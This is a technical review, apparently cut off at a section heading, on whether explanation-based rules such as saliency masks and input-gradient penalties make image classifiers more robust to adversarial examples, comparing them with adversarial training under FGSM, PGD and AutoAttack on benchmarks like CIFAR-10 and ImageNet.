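# Whether explanation-based rules can make neural classifiers more robust to adversarial examples

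## Adversarial examples, explanations and rules

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made small, deliberate changes so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, a neural network trained to recognise traffic signs correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a driver to notice, and the network labels the new picture "speed limit". A person would reject that label at once, because the sign is still red and eight-sided, and a European speed-limit sign is round.

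Some researchers want to build this objection into the classifier. In *NeuroShield*, Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026) give the example of a rule that a stop sign must be red and octagonal. If the network predicts a class without detecting that class's attributes, a second component can flag the contradiction, and they expect this filter to work even when the attack has misled the network. Explanation-based rules like this one constrain the evidence for a prediction, which may consist of pixels, human-readable attributes or logical statements. Researchers hope that an attacker must then fake the evidence as well as the label, and that the evidence is harder to fake.

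The rule depends on a judgement of whether the sign is octagonal, and often a neural network makes that judgement from the same attacked pixels. In NeuroShield, the shape, colour and class outputs are all computed from the same 512 numbers. Whether the rule blocks the attack therefore depends on how hard the attributes are to attack, and on what the attacker knows and is allowed to do.

### Threat models

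A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The definition that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use is a convenient starting point. A classifier $f$ gives every class $c$ a score $f_c(x)$ and predicts the class with the highest one. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, a perturbation $\delta$ produces an adversarial example within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ if

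$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The formula does not include human perception, but Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, explicitly require that the model be wrong while a person shown the same attacked input still gives the true class. The bound on $\delta$ is an imperfect proxy for this requirement.

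An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as "speed limit" rather than "no entry". *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives the usual distinction between attackers based on what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attacker typically sees only its outputs. A black-box attacker can also compute adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the real one. For a classifier with rules, white-box knowledge has to include the rules and the components that detect the attributes, since otherwise the test measures only the protection gained by keeping them secret.

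Most papers use a norm to limit how much an attack may change an image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 allows each colour channel of each pixel to move by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, whereas the usual ℓ2 budget for these images is 0.5.

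A sticker on a real stop sign fits neither description. The attacker can change a small region by any amount but nothing outside it, which is closer to a limit on the ℓ0 norm, the number of changed values. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model robust to changes spread across the whole input may be substantially weaker against sparse ones, so a result for ℓ∞ should not count as evidence about stickers. In tabular data, such as loan applications or network traffic records, the columns depend on one another, and an altered row is a threat only if it could really occur. A rule for such data may describe the limits on the attacker rather than the evidence the model uses, and these two uses are easy to confuse.

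Attackers can target a classifier's explanations as well as its predictions. Vadillo and colleagues distinguish attacks by their effect on each. An attack can leave the label correct but spoil the explanation, so that a bank rightly rejects a loan but tells the applicant the wrong reason. It can change the label while the explanation still fits the true class. Or it can change both, so that the explanation supports the mistake. If the stop sign is misclassified as a speed-limit sign, a check will catch the explanation "because red and octagonal", which breaks the rule, but not "because round with a red border", which satisfies every rule about speed-limit signs. An attacker who knows about the rule will aim for the second explanation. In a self-driving car, no person has time to read the explanation, so the rule helps only if a program checks it or if the rule has already changed what the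 network learned.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Most attacks use the input gradient, the derivative of the model's loss with respect to each input value. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta .$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget the right-hand side is largest when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

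$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To first order the loss rises by $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. That sum runs over thousands of values, which is why changes nobody can see are able to add up to a different label.

The approximation holds only near $x$. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form given by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the update is

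$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The step size is $\alpha$, the starting point $\delta^0$ is random, and the projection moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. They credit the one-step attack to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and the many-step attack to Madry and colleagues in 2017.

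Whoever runs PGD must still choose the number of steps, the step size and the loss, and a poor choice can make a defence look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices. It runs a fixed set of four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses random changes and the model's output scores instead of gradients.

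How much lower accuracy is under AutoAttack than under PGD depends on the model. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks from one training method reach 51.31% adversarial accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at a budget of 8/255. For the models of Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a well-chosen loss is only about one point higher than under AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square find no adversarial examples that the two PGD versions missed, as expected when a model has no gradient masking, meaning that its gradients don't mislead the attacker. If a rule-based defence is tested only with FGSM or a short PGD run, readers can't tell whether AutoAttack would lower its accuracy by one point or by nine.

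Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack reports accuracy at a single $\varepsilon$ and does not show how far the result is from the true worst case. When they varied $\varepsilon$, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks, which cannot work against every defence. Some defences have to be tested with an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

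### Adversarial training and the level to beat

The most widely used defence trains the network on attacked inputs. Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the worst permitted perturbation of each training image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate the solution. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training iteration with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

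Using FGSM in the inner loop of adversarial training reduces computation, but it is risky. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a network trained with plain FGSM at a perturbation budget of 12/255 kept a clean accuracy of 80.23% but had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. Some rule-based methods add their rule to FGSM training, and comparisons with their baseline mean little unless the baseline is tested with an attack stronger than FGSM.

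RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, using each defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack. An undefended network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The top entry, the largest model from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an adversarial accuracy of 73.71%. It was adversarially trained on the usual data plus 300 million synthetic images. MeanSparse ranks second because, although it scores 75.28% under plain AutoAttack, an attack adapted to its extra operator lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

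The table may be out of date, because *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that none of the 98 robust models in this track in July 2026 were from after 2024. Two preprints from 2026 claim higher figures. Wang replaces the final layer of existing robust models and reports 76.4% for a modified Bartoldson model, against 74.1% for the original. He used an evaluation protocol that he designed for the new layer because standard gradient attacks fail on it. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% for a network with random internal states and no adversarial training. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and say that their evaluation does not match RobustBench's protocol. RobustBench's maintainers are cautious about randomness because it often makes gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Until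 someone else has attacked these two models, 73.71% is the safer reference. Gains from established methods are much smaller. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports an improvement from 67.31% to 67.86% for a mid-sized network.

Many rule-based methods use a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, so it would be unfair to compare them with a record set using 300 million extra images. RobustBench has ResNet-18 entries at 52.48% without synthetic images and 55.54% with ten million synthetic images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports 50.45% for a one-step method that needs little compute. A rule that takes a ResNet-18 from 0% to 30% on CIFAR-10 would leave it well below what plain adversarial training already achieves.

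Making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared the models in this track with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found a mean loss of 7.59 percentage points. A rule might help with this loss, even without a record of results.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predict that adversarial accuracy levels off near 90%, however much computing power one adds. In a small study, they found about the same limit for people. The original label no longer fits roughly a tenth of the attacked images. For those images, the norm bound does not ensure that a person sees no difference, and no rule about evidence could or should recover the original label.

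### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each input value a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. The simplest one uses the input gradient of the predicted class's score,

$$s_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| ,$$

and displays the result as an image in which bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Other methods mask regions of the input and record how the prediction changes, or use the activations inside the network. For the stop sign one would like to see the outline and the lettering light up, and not the sky behind them.

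The gradient map and the attack are close relatives. For the usual cross-entropy loss, with $p_c$ the probability the model gives to class $c$,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)\,\nabla_x f_c(x),$$

where the bracket subtracts 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient that FGSM follows is a weighted sum of the gradients from which one draws the saliency maps. A constraint on the maps thus reaches directly into the quantity that the attacker exploits, and this is the best technical reason to expect something from such constraints.

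Saliency maps are also fragile. Vadillo and colleagues review experiments in which tiny changes to an image produce a completely different saliency map while the label stays the same. One explanation in that literature is that the decision boundary of a deep network bends so sharply that the gradient changes direction over a very short distance.

### Where a rule can act

Researchers have put rules in four places. The table shows how each placement would apply to the stop sign and what the attacker faces after training.

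| The rule acts on | Example | What the attacker meets |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, during training | High saliency must lie on the sign and not on the background | An ordinary network with different weights |
| Predicted attributes, during training | Confidence in "stop" requires confidence in "red" and "octagonal" | A network with extra outputs for attributes, and no check unless the designer adds one |
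| Finished predictions | A program rejects or corrects "speed limit" if the detected shape is an octagon | A network and a separate check |
| The structure of the model | The class score can come only from attributes, or from similarity to stored examples | A network that uses the rule in every prediction |

Rules that act during training usually take the form of a penalty,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{rule}},$$

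where $\lambda$ sets how much the rule counts against ordinary accuracy. The penalty can only shape the weights. If the network satisfies the rule on the training images and violates it on an attacked one, nothing happens. On the other hand such a network is easy to test, because PGD and AutoAttack apply to it without modification.

A check on finished predictions can respond to a violation, and it works with a network trained by someone else. The attacker must then fool both the network and the check, which is the joint attack on label and evidence described above. Testing is also harder because a logical check often has a yes-or-no step that blocks gradients, so a standard attack may fail even though adversarial examples exist. The same applies to some models with rules in their structure. A high score for either design can be compared with 73.71% only if the design has been tested with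 an adaptive attack.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Several studies from 2018 and 2019 found that robust models, particularly adversarially trained ones, have clearer saliency maps, which look more like the object to a person. Vadillo and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that improving a model's explainability is a promising way to make it robust. Only this hypothesis, if true, would give a reason to use explanation-based rules as a defence, because the earlier finding is about how robust training affects explanations, not about what happens when someone imposes clear explanations directly.

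In one simple case the two claims come to the same thing. Take a linear classifier that predicts by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, and so the smallest successful perturbation, is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} .$$

The input gradient of this classifier is $w$ everywhere, so the same expression also measures how well the image aligns with its own saliency map. Optimising either alignment or robustness therefore improves the other. Etmann and colleagues argued in 2019 that alignment and distance from the boundary are similarly related in neural networks.

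A deep network can have clean saliency maps and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, for two reasons. First, the gradient changes from point to point. Training can force a clean map at each training image and still leave a sharp change in the gradient a few brightness steps away, where PGD arrives after one or two updates. Second, the damage from a one-step attack grows with $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, which can be large even when the map looks sensible to a person. For example, a penalty that removes all saliency from the sky still lets an attacker alter the pixels of the sign.

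*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks* (2020) trains a network so that its input gradients resemble natural images. Its RobustBench entry has a clean accuracy of 93.79% but an adversarial accuracy of 0.26%. This shows that image-like gradients are not enough to make a network robust, though one failed method does not refute the second claim.

A proper test of the claim requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to measure its contribution. It must compare two networks with the same architecture, data and training attack, one with the rule and one without, and the attack used in the final evaluation must be strong enough to test both. The ablation matters most when a method combines a rule with adversarial training, as Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues do for traffic signs, because adversarial training alone would account for part of any improvement over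 an undefended network.

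## Telling a model which inputs to rely on

The most direct explanation-based rule lists the inputs that a prediction should not depend on. For the stop sign, a person marks the sky and the road in each training photograph, and the loss goes up whenever the saliency map is bright there. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives such a rule for any classifier with computable gradients.

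They were concerned with flawed training data rather than attackers. One of their examples is a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The hospital's records showed better outcomes for patients with asthma, but only because doctors had treated them more intensively. Such a model scores well on other records from the same hospital but would endanger patients if doctors used it to decide who needs care. Someone who inspects the model's explanations can notice the mistake and use the rule to correct it.

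### Right for the right reasons

Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if a person has marked input $d$ of training image $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. With $p_{nk}$ the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}} .$$

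The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second term takes the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities, keeps only the marked inputs, and adds up the squares. The third is a standard penalty on large weights. The second term is zero for any image with no marked inputs, so annotators can cover just part of the training set.

Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients on the relevant inputs, because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the image is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also chose to penalize reliance on the marked pixels rather than delete them, since a person's marks may be imprecise.

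Accuracy on held-out data, the usual basis for choosing a weight such as $\lambda_1$, is a poor guide here because the held-out images contain the same misleading clue as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. If $\lambda_1$ is much higher, the cross-entropy has little influence on training and the model does no better than guessing.

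Summing over the classes made training slightly more stable, but it has a side effect. Suppose there are two classes, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The penalised derivative is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big) = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d},$$

which is zero at $p = \tfrac12$ however strongly the marked pixel affects the log-odds. The rule therefore has least effect on images near the decision boundary, and an attacker has to move an image across that boundary.

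### The decoy experiments

The main image experiment uses a modified version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a 4 × 4 grey patch in a random corner of each image. The shade of the patch indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network with two hidden layers reaches 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On the version with patches, its training accuracy is 99.6% but its test accuracy falls to 55%, because it has learned to rely on the patch. When the mask covers the patches, test accuracy returns to its level on ordinary MNIST.

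They repeated the experiment with tabular data by joining measurements of iris flowers to measurements of tumours, so that either set was enough to predict the label. The network's average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test rows. When they trained the network with the flower columns marked as irrelevant, removing those columns barely changed its accuracy.

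A third dataset shows how many annotations the method needs. Its images have 5 × 5 pixels, and two clues separate the classes equally well: whether the four corners have the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. An ordinary network learned the corner clue every time. Penalising reliance on the corners made it learn the other clue. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. A mask can also reduce the number of training examples needed. When it ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the mask.

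If nobody knows which inputs are misleading, one can train a network, mark the inputs where its gradients are largest, and train another network not to rely on them. On the digits with patches, a single repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy. A person still has to decide which of the resulting networks relies on the more sensible inputs.

These are good results for a known false clue but weak evidence about adversarial examples. The test patches vary at random in a region that the mask already covers, and nobody searched for the shade that would do the most damage. Ross and colleagues ran no attacks and mention adversarial robustness only as a possible use of the method.

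### From marked pixels to the whole gradient

If the mask marks every pixel, the rule no longer distinguishes the sign from the sky and simply asks for small gradients everywhere. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, treats this as a special case of the same framework, in which a good explanation is a simple one. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already tested it as a defence. Their training problem is

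$$\min_\theta \; \sum_n \Big( L(f_\theta(x_n),y_n) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)\big\|_2^2 \Big).$$

Drucker and Le Cun had proposed nearly the same penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. They called it double backpropagation because it requires differentiating a derivative, which slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. The FGSM adversarial training that Ross and Doshi-Velez used for comparison came closer to tripling it.

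The case for the penalty as a defence follows from the linear approximation behind FGSM. Write $g = \nabla_x L$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Under an ℓ∞ budget no $|\delta_i|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x) \;\approx\; \sum_i g_i\delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i|g_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

FGSM reaches this bound exactly in the linear approximation. Under an ℓ2 budget, the bound is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the attacker can change only the pixels in a set $S$, each by up to $\varepsilon$, the bound is $\varepsilon\sum_{i\in S}|g_i|$. A small attack therefore raises the loss less when the network's gradients are smaller in the appropriate norm.

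Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient $g$ but tested against FGSM, for which the relevant norm is ℓ1. Since $\|g\|_1 \le \sqrt d\,\|g\|_2$, and $\sqrt d$ is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a small ℓ2 norm gives only a loose guarantee. Finlay and Oberman's *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) matches the penalty to the attack, using the ℓ1 norm against ℓ∞ perturbations.

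With the ℓ1 norm, the penalty approximates adversarial training. Replacing each training image with its FGSM version changes the loss, to first order, to $L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1$, which is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty of weight $\varepsilon$. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) gives this interpretation of a gradient-norm penalty. This makes it harder to credit the rule separately from adversarial training.

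The approximation has an error, and Finlay and Oberman include it in their bound. They measure the loss by $\ell(x)$, the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, which is negative as long as the prediction is right. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the true change in $\ell$ can exceed the linear estimate within the budget. No attack of size $\varepsilon$ succeeds if

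$$-\ell(x) \;-\; \omega(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*,$$

where the star stands for the ℓ1 norm if the attack is ℓ∞, and for the ℓ2 norm if it is ℓ2. The margin $-\ell(x)$ has to be large, while both the gradient and the error $\omega(\varepsilon)$ have to be small. A defence that halves all the scores also halves the gradients, and the attacker then needs exactly the same perturbation as before. In practice, Finlay and Oberman can only estimate $\omega(\varepsilon)$ by sampling, so for a real network the condition is a heuristic and not a proof.

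The error term matters most in networks built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so their slope jumps at zero. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, point out that in such a network, even a gradient of exactly zero at every training image does not guarantee a safe neighbourhood around those images.

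### Transferred examples and human judges

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on three sets of greyscale images: MNIST, photographed house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). For each set, they trained the same small convolutional network in four ways: without a defence, with adversarial training on FGSM images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, with the gradient penalty, and with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened probabilities. They then used FGSM and a targeted version of it to generate adversarial images against each network, and tested all four networks on those images.

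On adversarial examples made for other networks, the gradient-penalised network was the most accurate at large perturbation budgets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget used in its training. Some of the penalty's advantage may arise because Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the $\lambda$ with the best validation accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, subject to a limit on the loss of clean accuracy.

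The white-box results were worse. Ross and Doshi-Velez write that the gradient-penalised networks seem vulnerable to attacks on their own gradients, and that the resulting images fooled all the other networks equally well. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN against white-box attacks and against examples from ordinary substitute networks. But no network in that comparison withstood examples made on a gradient-penalised substitute, which an attacker who guesses the defence can train.

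They also tested whether people find the attacked images convincing. Eleven subjects each saw 30 images that a network had misclassified as the attacker's target, and named their first and second choice of label for each. The MNIST images came from JSMA, an attack that changes one or two pixels at a time until the network predicts the target. The SVHN images came from a multi-step targeted gradient attack. In the table, the network's mistake counts as reasonable if the subject named the target as either choice or found the image unrecognisable.

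| Images and judgement | Undefended network | Gradient penalty | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person chose the target | 2.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| SVHN: person chose the target | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 41.8% | 23.5% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 81.5% | 25.4% |

With the penalty, attacks on MNIST had to make the image look more like the target digit. In those 16.4% of cases, the image is no longer an adversarial example by the definition of Vadillo and colleagues, which requires that a person still see the true class. The SVHN figures are harder to interpret because people already chose the target for 40.0% of the images made against the undefended network. The study was a pilot, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between undefended and penalised networks. It also didn't test adversarially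 trained networks, so it can't show whether the effect is specific to the penalty.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

Ross's thesis describes the penalty's robustness as "comparable or better than adversarial training". That adversarial training used one FGSM step. Later researchers compared gradient penalties with training on PGD images and tested the models with stronger attacks. The table gives accuracies from two of these studies. The CIFAR-10 rows are from Finlay and Oberman, and the ImageNet rows are from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes.

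| Data, attack and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four attacks, ε = 8/255, ResNeXt-34 | Undefended | 95.64% | 1.06% |
| | ℓ1 gradient penalty | 90.98% | 41.31% |
| | Adversarial training | 83.67% | 53.98% |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack, ε = 4/255, Swin transformer | Undefended | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| | ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| | Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% |
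| ImageNet, AutoAttack, ε = 4/255, ResNet-50 with ReLU | ℓ1 gradient penalty | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| | Adversarial training | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack, ε = 4/255, ResNet-50 with GELU | ℓ1 gradient penalty | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| | Adversarial training | 59.34% | 32.64% |

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, one of them gradient-free, and used the smallest successful perturbation for each image. At 8/255, a network adversarially trained for that budget did 12.7 percentage points better than their penalised network, though the penalised network kept 7.3 points more clean accuracy and took 5 hours to train instead of 12. They describe adversarial training as better by about five points, which at 8/255 is true only of a network adversarially trained at the smaller budget of 2/255. For their ImageNet networks, trained with an ℓ2 penalty, the error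 under attack at 8/255 was 95.93% even when any of the model's five best guesses could count as correct.

Woods and colleagues penalised the gradients of randomly chosen class scores, replaced the ReLU with a smoother unit and made several other changes. They measured robustness as the area between a model's accuracy curve and that of a trivial classifier, over ℓ2 perturbations of every size. On CIFAR-10 they report a score of 0.0197 for their network and 0.0124 for an adversarially trained one. However, their network's accuracy on clean images is only 68.4%, against 90.9% for the adversarially trained network, and it is more accurate only when perturbations have an ℓ2 length above about 0.72, which is larger than the usual budget of 0.5. They used only gradient-based attacks, so their result is less reliable than the AutoAttack figures.

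The strongest evidence for the penalty is from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image network with smooth units, with the penalty and without attacked images. It reached 92% of the adversarial accuracy of the adversarially trained version, with about 63% as much computation per batch. A slightly heavier penalty raised its adversarial accuracy to 52.48% and lowered its clean accuracy to 76.20%. Under a 100-step PGD attack, its accuracy stayed within ten points of the adversarially trained network's at every budget up to 32/255, and fell towards zero as the budget grew. That fall suggests the attack was working, because accuracy that stays high under unlimited changes usually means the attack has failed.

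They also ran an ablation on the activation function, which may explain why earlier attempts did worse. In a pretrained ResNet-50, they replaced only the ReLUs with GELUs, a smooth alternative. This raised adversarial accuracy from 6.82% to 30.00% with the gradient penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. Their explanation is that a ReLU network's gradient is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent on a gradient penalty is not guaranteed to work.

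Their measurements also fit the first-order bound. In publicly available Swin models of the same size, the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 3,892 without a defence and 37 after adversarial training. Within the adversarially trained model, the average was 11 on images where a PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded.

### Where a model looks and how sensitive it is

A small linear example separates the effect of the mask from the effect of the gradient's size. A model reads 100 pixels, of which 20 lie on the object, and adds up the pixel values with weights $w_i$. Model A gives every pixel a weight of 0.1. Model B obeys the location rule perfectly, with a weight of 0.5 on each object pixel and 0 on the background. On a uniform image where every pixel has the value $c$, both models have the same score:

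$$100 \times 0.1\,c = 20 \times 0.5\,c = 10c .$$

The input gradient of a linear model is $w$ everywhere, so the first-order bounds are exact. The table gives the largest change in the score each attacker can cause.

| What the attacker may change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by up to ε (ℓ∞) | 100 × 0.1ε = 10ε | 20 × 0.5ε = 10ε |
| All pixels, with a total ℓ2 length of ε | √(100 × 0.1²) ε = ε | √(20 × 0.5²) ε ≈ 2.24ε |
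| Only the background, each pixel by up to ε | 80 × 0.1ε = 8ε | 0 |
| Any single pixel by up to ε | 0.1ε | 0.5ε |

Following the rule makes model B immune to an attacker who can hang a poster behind the stop sign but can't touch the sign. It makes no difference under the ℓ∞ budget that most benchmarks use. Against an ℓ2 attacker, it makes the model less robust, because the attacker needs less than half the perturbation to cause the same change. Model B is also five times as sensitive to its most important pixel, so a small sticker on the sign is more dangerous to it.

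The same holds for any non-negative weights that keep the score on the uniform image at $10c$. Such weights must add up to 10, and their sum is the ℓ1 norm, so moving weight from the background to the object cannot change it. The ℓ2 norm is smallest when the weight is spread evenly, and with $k$ pixels in use it is at least $10/\sqrt{k}$. Relying on fewer pixels therefore lowers the best achievable ℓ2 robustness, even when those pixels belong to the object.

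The two kinds of penalty also rank the models differently. Applied to the gradient of the score, the mask penalty is 80 × 0.1² = 0.8 for model A and 0 for model B. The squared ℓ2 penalty on the whole gradient is 1 for model A and 5 for model B, so it is lower for the model that breaks the location rule. The ℓ1 penalty is 10 for both.

Real networks also have negative weights, which makes the location rule more likely to help. If we give model B 80 background weights, 40 of +0.1 and 40 of −0.1, they cancel on a uniform image and leave the score at $10c$. But an ℓ∞ attacker can choose the sign of every change, and can now shift the score by 18ε. Masking the background reduces this to 10ε without changing the score on a uniform image. Undefended networks may have a lot of this useless sensitivity. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that their undefended network's saliency was concentrated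 in the flat parts of images, whereas robust networks had theirs along the edges. However, flat regions can also be part of the object, as on a uniformly coloured sign.

Even so, a mask can remove only the sensitivity on the background. Adversarial training lowered the ℓ1 norm of the Swin model's gradient about a hundredfold. For a mask to do the same while leaving the object's gradients unchanged, about 99% of the original sensitivity would have to be on the background. If the object filled a fifth of the image and the sensitivity were spread evenly, the mask would lower the norm at most fivefold. The reduction would be smaller if training moved some of the weight removed from the background onto the object, as in model B.

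A location rule restricts where the gradient may be non-zero, while a sensitivity limit caps its total size. The location rule needs a person who knows that the sky is irrelevant to a stop sign, and it protects against changes to the sky. The sensitivity limit needs no such knowledge, because a mask that marks every pixel contains no information about signs. The limit's good results under AutoAttack are therefore evidence for smooth networks and small gradients, and shouldn't count as evidence that human judgements about relevant pixels make a network robust.

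Training can also constrain the pattern of the gradient without constraining its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin transformer to align its class gradients with the edges in each image. It reached 35.02% accuracy under the same AutoAttack test, although the gradients may also have shrunk during training.

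## Making gradients match explanations

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarial training has a side effect of making a network's input gradients highlight features that people also find important. An ordinary network's gradients look mostly like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this effect as the alignment between an image and its saliency map. In their experiments, the link between alignment and robustness was stronger in more linear networks.

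The reverse claim is that training a network to have clear gradients makes it robust, even without training on attacked images. A rule based on this claim defines what a saliency map should look like. This is more specific than requiring small gradients, and it doesn't need a person to mark irrelevant pixels.

### Why robust networks have clear gradients

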